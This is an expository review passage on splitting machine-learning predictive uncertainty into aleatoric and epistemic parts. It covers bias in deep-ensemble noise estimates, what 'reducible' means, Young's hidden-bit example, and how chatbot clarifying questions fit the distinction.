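The first term is the noise, which is aleatoric. The second is the squared bias, which comes from approximation error and estimation bias. The last is the variance, which comes from data and procedural uncertainty.

A method that compares candidates can detect only the variance. As with the straight lines earlier, it may count a mistake that all the candidates share as noise. Many networks predict both an average and a noise variance, and they learn the variance from how far the outcomes fall from the predicted average. Its expected value is

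$$\mathbb{E}\left[\hat{\sigma}^2(x)\right] = \sigma^2(x) + \left(f(x) - \hat{f}(x)\right)^2.$$

If the true noise variance is 0.01 and the predicted average is off by 0.5, the network will estimate a noise variance of about 0.26.

Jiménez and colleagues demonstrated the problem on artificial data, for which they knew the true curve and noise. The outcome follows the curve sin(1/(5(x + 0.16)³)), with a noise variance of x⁴. Between x = 0 and x = 0.4, the curve goes through more than seven full cycles with hardly any noise, while further right it is smooth but noisy. They trained a deep ensemble of ten networks on the same data, each starting from different random weights. On the left, the networks failed to learn the curve, which Jiménez and colleagues attribute to regularization. The ensemble's predictions there were wrong, but its estimate of epistemic uncertainty was low and its estimate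 of noise was far above the true level.

They also argue that existing methods miss part of the variance. Since the members of a deep ensemble all train on the same data, their disagreement reflects only procedural uncertainty. To find the full variance, Jiménez and colleagues generated 20 datasets and trained ten networks on each. They then compared the variance among these 200 networks with the epistemic variance that various methods reported:

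| Source of the variance | 100 training cases | 500 training cases |
|---|---|---|
| 200 networks on 20 datasets | 0.041 | 0.013 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| Variational inference | 0.079 | 0.009 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 2.131 | 0.378 |
| Laplace approximation | 4.211 | 0.487 |

Each network in a bootstrap ensemble trains on its own random sample of the data. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random neurons for each prediction. The last three methods approximate a Bayesian distribution over a network's weights.

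In Jiménez and colleagues' own figures, the estimates from all three Bayesian approximations exceed the full variance with 100 cases, and two still do with 500, although the text says that all the methods fall below it. With 100 cases, the Laplace estimate is about a hundred times the full variance. They attribute such high values to a failure to learn the curve. Their advice to treat epistemic estimates as lower bounds on reducible uncertainty therefore suits deep ensembles better than it suits the Bayesian approximations.

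They repeated the comparison on the durations of 1.2 million New York taxi trips from 2016, splitting the trips into 100 separate subsets and training five networks on each. The variance among the 500 networks averaged about 0.0129 (on a logarithmic scale of duration), of which 0.0096 was procedural. The estimate from a deep ensemble trained on 1% of the trips was 0.0083, close to the procedural part and well below the total.

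The taxi data provide weaker evidence about bias. Nobody knows the true noise in taxi trips, so Jiménez and colleagues estimated it with five networks trained on all the data. Any mistake those networks share would inflate this estimate too. The deep ensemble's noise variance exceeded this estimate by only 0.0004 on average, out of 0.122. The difference was larger where the predictions were worst.

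These findings qualify the survey's claim that model uncertainty essentially disappears for flexible models. Jiménez and colleagues, who include Waegeman, agree that the gap between f* and h* vanishes for a sufficiently flexible network. But regularization and limited data can push the trained network, ĥ, away from h* in the same direction every time. The survey would class this error as approximation uncertainty, which disagreement among candidates doesn't fully measure.

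Jiménez and colleagues conclude that second-order methods can never represent epistemic uncertainty completely, because the bias depends on the unknown truth. The derivation by Alamri and colleagues has the same limit, since its bias term requires the true distribution. Jiménez and colleagues recommend assessing bias separately, with held-out data or expert knowledge, which can expose some of it. The loss on held-out data is not enough by itself, because noise and bias both raise it. Repeated observations at the same input can separate the two. If the outcomes at one input have a variance of 0.01 but the network's estimate is 0.26, most of the estimated noise is the network's error.

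## Whether "reducible" separates the two kinds of uncertainty

Repeated observations at one input can separate noise from error, but which observations share an input depends on what people record. If a hospital records only one blood marker, two patients with the same value are the same input. If the hospital adds a second test that distinguishes the ill from the healthy, uncertainty that looked like chance disappears. Hüllermeier and Waegeman call aleatoric uncertainty irreducible, but they also raise this difficulty and ask what "reducible" means.

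### Dependence on the setting

Hüllermeier and Waegeman answer that both kinds of uncertainty depend on the setting (X, Y, H, P), which consists of the inputs, the outcomes, the hypothesis space and the data distribution. While the setting stays fixed, the learner can reduce its uncertainty by observing more training data. But a learner may also be free to change the setting, for example by recording another feature of each case. In the survey's illustration, two classes overlap along a single feature, so the class of a point in the overlap is uncertain even with unlimited data. Adding a second feature places the same points in a plane, where the classes no longer overlap.

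The earlier example with three inputs shows where the uncertainty goes. The outcome had a variance of 0.09 at every input, and the learner predicted 0.5 everywhere, with an expected loss of 0.25. Now add a feature z that always equals the outcome, like a perfect medical test. The best predictor simply reads off z, so the aleatoric part falls from 0.09 to 0. Suppose that the six training records do not include z, so the learner still predicts 0.5. It is now off by 0.5 in every case:

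| | Without z | With z |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric part | 0.09 | 0 |
| Epistemic error | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Expected loss | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The predictions and the loss are the same as before, but 0.09 has moved from one row to the other. The learner could now predict perfectly with a lookup table built from six new records, one for each combination of x and z. Without z, no amount of data would bring the loss below 0.09.

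Hüllermeier and Waegeman say that adding features generally reduces aleatoric uncertainty and increases epistemic uncertainty, because the learner needs more data to fit a more complicated model. This is too strong, since an irrelevant feature makes fitting harder without removing any randomness, and even a useful feature reduces randomness only on average. Suppose that 10% of patients are ill, and a new test shows that 80% of all patients are certainly healthy while the other 20% each have an even chance of being ill. The average variance falls from 0.09 to 0.05, but it rises to 0.25 for the patients who might be ill.

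The survey quotes Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen to support the view that the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are unambiguous only within a particular model, but their position differs slightly from the survey's. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen classify an uncertainty by whether the modeler sees a way to reduce it, so two engineers with the same model could label it differently because only one of them is planning further measurements. In the survey, the setting determines the label, so two engineers working in the same setting have to agree.

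Gruber and colleagues also treat the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty as dependent on the model and the data. A die roll is random if nobody measures anything, but would be predictable if someone could measure every relevant physical quantity. Their own wording mixes the two views. In their introduction, they describe adding input features as one way to reduce epistemic uncertainty, but under their formal definition, the variance of the outcome given the recorded inputs is aleatoric, so a new feature would reduce aleatoric uncertainty instead.

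The distribution P is also part of the setting. The survey's example of a coin that someone may swap between tosses is easier to analyze if one knows how the swaps happen. Suppose a new coin replaces the old one before every toss, and every bias is equally likely. The results then look exactly like tosses of a fair coin, so the aleatoric uncertainty is 1 bit per toss if the setting includes only the results. It falls to an average of 0.72 bits if the setting also includes each coin's bias as an input.

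### Where model error belongs

The hypothesis space H is also part of the setting, which causes a dispute about what to call the error from a poor choice of H. In the earlier example, this error made up 0.142 of the best straight line's 0.232 loss, and only a different hypothesis space could remove it.

The survey first describes epistemic uncertainty as a lack of knowledge about f*, but its conclusion describes it as a lack of knowledge about h*. The 0.142 is epistemic under the first description but neither epistemic nor aleatoric under the second, because a learner that has found the best line knows h*, and the error does not come from chance.

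Kirchhof and colleagues cite the survey for both sides of the dispute. They first cite it for the view that aleatoric uncertainty is the uncertainty that remains with the Bayes-optimal model. That model is optimal only within its class, so they take this view to imply that if the class contains only lines, the error of the best line is irreducible and therefore aleatoric. They then cite the survey for the opposing point that choosing a stronger class of models can also reduce uncertainty, which would make the same error epistemic.

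The survey's terms suggest the first reading, since h* is the "Bayes predictor" and f* is the "pointwise Bayes predictor". But Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe aleatoric uncertainty as what remains given full knowledge of P, and this remainder does not depend on H. By this standard, the aleatoric part is 0.09 for both lines and lookup tables.

Some later work supports the first view. Kirchhof and colleagues quote a 2022 paper in which Viktor Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman require that "all epistemic uncertainty should disappear" as the sample size goes to infinity. The error of the best line never disappears, so under that requirement it could not be epistemic. The requirement causes trouble only when H does not contain f*, and the survey assumes most of the time that it does.

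The second view seems better because, under the first, the amount of chance in a patient's illness would depend on the analyst's choice of model class. Kirchhof and colleagues point out that the label also has practical consequences. A practitioner who takes the whole 0.232 for irreducible noise has no reason to try a richer model, which could remove more than half of it. Jiménez and colleagues, including Waegeman, likewise treat bias as part of epistemic uncertainty.

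On the second view, however, "reducible" can no longer mean "reducible by more data". There must also be a reason why a new hypothesis space reduces epistemic uncertainty while a new feature changes the problem, since H and X are both parts of the setting. One reason is that f* depends on the inputs, the outcomes, the distribution and the loss, but not on H. A better hypothesis space can therefore bring the learner closer to the same f*, while a new feature replaces f* with a different predictor.

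Physicists call error that more data cannot remove "systematic". Haußmann and colleagues call model bias a "systematic" epistemic uncertainty, and variation due to limited data or imperfect training a "statistical" one. These terms may confuse readers of the survey, which uses "statistical" as another name for aleatoric uncertainty and "systematic" for epistemic uncertainty.

### Which new data count

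Even with the right hypothesis space, more data may not help if they come from the wrong inputs. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves this with a small example. A single fair coin flip fixes a hidden bit J at 0 or 1. Every training input is 0, and the labels there are fair coin flips independent of J. The learner must predict the label at input 1, which equals J.

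A drug trial could have the same structure. Suppose the trial enrolls only adults, half of whom recover with or without the drug, and the drug cures either every child or none. Doctors want to know whether it will cure a particular child. They can find out by treating one child, but not by enrolling more adults, however many they add.

In Young's example, the learner gives each label at input 1 a probability of one half, so its total uncertainty is 1 bit. Someone who knew J would be certain of the label, so the aleatoric part is 0 and the mutual-information measure is 1 bit. A million more training cases would not reduce this uncertainty, because they contain no information about J, but a single observation at input 1 would remove it.

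Young concludes that two common definitions of epistemic uncertainty cannot both be right. One equates it with the mutual-information measure, and the other with the part of the uncertainty that vanishes with more training data. The whole bit is epistemic by the first definition, but none of it is by the second. The whole bit would then have to be aleatoric, but the aleatoric part is 0.

To resolve the conflict, Young makes reducibility depend on how one is allowed to collect data, and divides uncertainty into three parts:

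- Aleatoric uncertainty remains even for someone who knows J.
- Sample-reducible epistemic uncertainty shrinks with more data from the training distribution.
- Mechanism-reducible epistemic uncertainty shrinks only if the data come from somewhere else.

Separating the last two is useful in practice because they call for different actions. A researcher cannot tell from a single epistemic number whether to collect more data or different data.

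Young treats the survey as adopting the same criterion as Kendall and Gal, who define epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty that can be "explained away given enough data". But Hüllermeier and Waegeman write only that it can be reduced "in principle", and in their Swahili example the helpful information comes from a dictionary, not from training data. They also describe epistemic uncertainty as a lack of knowledge about the perfect predictor. In Young's example, the learner does not know that the perfect prediction at input 1 is J, so the uncertainty is epistemic, and an observation at input 1 is the additional information that removes it.

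This reply saves the definition in terms of knowledge. Young anticipates it, and argues that it gives up the claim about training data and makes reducibility relative to a way of collecting data, as the three-part division does. If any information may count, "reducible" seems to mean only that a better-informed observer would not have the uncertainty. The definition then depends entirely on the lack of knowledge, and reducibility is no longer a separate test. The reply also fits poorly with the survey's conclusion, where Hüllermeier and Waegeman write of removing the uncertainty with additional data.

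Young adds that practice often follows the narrower definition, whichever definition researchers would endorse. Active-learning programs respond to high epistemic uncertainty by sampling more from the same source. Researchers validate their estimates of epistemic uncertainty by showing that the estimates shrink as the dataset grows. At least one widely used method, deep evidential regression, builds this shrinkage into its formula.

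Another defense relies on the survey's fixed setting, in which the same distribution P produces the training data and the cases to predict. If input 1 never occurs under P, the formula p(y | x) = p(x, y)/p(x) gives 0/0, so the perfect predictor has no definite value there. If input 1 has any positive probability, more data eventually remove the uncertainty, as Young acknowledges, though this may take a great deal of data. If one training case in a thousand has input 1, an average of 0.90 bits of uncertainty remains after 100 cases, and it takes about 5,000 cases to bring the average below 0.01 bits.

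So Young's example lies just outside the survey's setting, but someone may still have to make predictions there, and a warning would be most useful for inputs that the training data do not cover. Ensembles may not provide one either. Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on a noisy version of the problem, in which the label at input 1 differs from J 10% of the time. The true mutual information is 0.53 bits, but the estimate from the networks' disagreement fell from 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 bits, because all the networks learned to predict one half, which is the best prediction without knowing J.

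Additional data can raise the mutual-information measure. Suppose two fair coins have already landed, and a sensor reports only whether they match. Before the report, knowing the first coin would not help to predict the second. Afterwards, it would reveal the second exactly, so the mutual information between them rises from 0 to 1 bit. The total uncertainty about the second coin stays at 1 bit, so, as with the added feature, only the way it is classified has changed.

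Young also observed an increase with ordinary training data, in a simulation with random smooth curves. At a point outside the range of the training inputs, the measure rose from 0.017 bits with 2 cases to 0.021 bits with 32. This is weaker evidence against the survey than it looks, because the hidden variable in the simulation is only which of two random processes produced the curve. Ignorance of the curve itself therefore counts as aleatoric, but Hüllermeier and Waegeman would count it as epistemic too. Epistemic uncertainty would then be the total minus a fixed amount of noise, so it could not rise on average as data accumulate, because the total cannot.

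### Questions that a chatbot can ask

A chatbot can also reduce its uncertainty without new training data, by asking the user what they mean. Kirchhof and colleagues give the example of a user who asks when the first Harry Potter film came out, which depends on the country. They cite Sewon Min and others (2020), who found that 56% of the test questions in Natural Questions, a collection of Google searches, are ambiguous in ways like this.

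Kirchhof and colleagues argue that the labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" lose their meaning when a user asks a chatbot a question without saying which country they mean. The uncertainty can be called aleatoric if the conversation so far is taken as given, since nothing in the text settles which country the user has in mind. On that view, a follow-up question produces a new input instead of reducing the uncertainty at the old one. But the uncertainty can equally be called epistemic, because the chatbot can ask. They also apply an argument by Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, on which the uncertainty is epistemic until the chatbot stops asking questions and aleatoric from then on, unless it comes up with another question.

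The user's reply resembles the survey's added feature, but it changes only the input, not the setting. In a table of patient records, a new column changes the input space X. For a chatbot, X contains every text up to some length, so it already includes the conversation both before and after the reply. Kirchhof and colleagues chose the chatbot example to rule out the objection that new information changes the setting.

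Fixing the setting still answers part of the objection. Aleatoric uncertainty belongs to a particular input, so it can be high for the short conversation and low for the longer one, just as it can differ between two patients, without any uncertainty having to be relabelled. But the word "irreducible" fails, because the chatbot can reduce its uncertainty by moving to a different input, without learning anything new about f*. A learner can't do this in supervised learning as the survey describes it, because it receives x and must predict y.

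Kirchhof and colleagues do not want to abandon the old terms. They accept that the distinction still matters during training, particularly for choosing which cases to label, and that the words quickly convey what a method is for. In a version of their argument on ICLR Blogposts, they ask researchers who use the terms to define them each time and state what task the estimate should solve.

The two terms need definitions because researchers disagree about which kind of uncertainty a clarifying question reduces. Bairu Hou and others (2024) generate possible clarifications of a question and calculate how much the entropy of the answer falls on average. They call this fall aleatoric, because it comes from the ambiguity of the input, and they call the remaining entropy epistemic. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing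 Reliable LLMs*, define epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty that an available experiment can reduce. They count a clarifying question as an experiment, so they consider the same fall epistemic. They object that Hou and others call it aleatoric while proposing to reduce it.

In *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026) object to labelling the entropy that remains after clarification as epistemic, since the answer may be random even for someone who knows exactly what the user means. They avoid the dispute by fixing the available information at the user's original text and treating all the uncertainty a perfect predictor would then have as aleatoric. They divide this into specification uncertainty, which is the part that learning the user's meaning would remove on average, and residual aleatoric uncertainty, which is the rest. Uncertainty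 from the predictor's own shortcomings is a separate, epistemic term.

Suppose a yes-or-no question has two equally likely meanings, and the answer is "yes" with probability 0.9 under one and 0.1 under the other. Before clarification, a perfect predictor gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, so its uncertainty is 1 bit. After clarification, its uncertainty is 0.47 bits. The difference, 0.53 bits, is the specification uncertainty.

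The noisy version of Young's example gives the same 0.53 bits by the same arithmetic, but there the uncertainty counts as epistemic. A single question or observation helps in both cases, so reducibility cannot explain the different labels. Lack of knowledge about the best predictor can explain them, because Young's hidden bit is the same for every case and anyone who learns it can make better predictions at input 1 from then on. A user's meaning, however, belongs to one conversation, so even a perfect predictor would not know what the next user means.

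In tests with a small Gemma language model, Vashurin and colleagues found that separating out specification uncertainty helps to detect unclear questions. On AmbigQA, a set of 1,971 ambiguous and unambiguous questions, the specification estimate was higher for a random ambiguous question than for a random unambiguous one 66% of the time. The figure for the usual aleatoric estimate was 50%, which is no better than chance. On 1,000 pairs of intact and deliberately damaged questions, the advantage was smaller, with 78% for the specification estimate and 74% for the aleatoric one.
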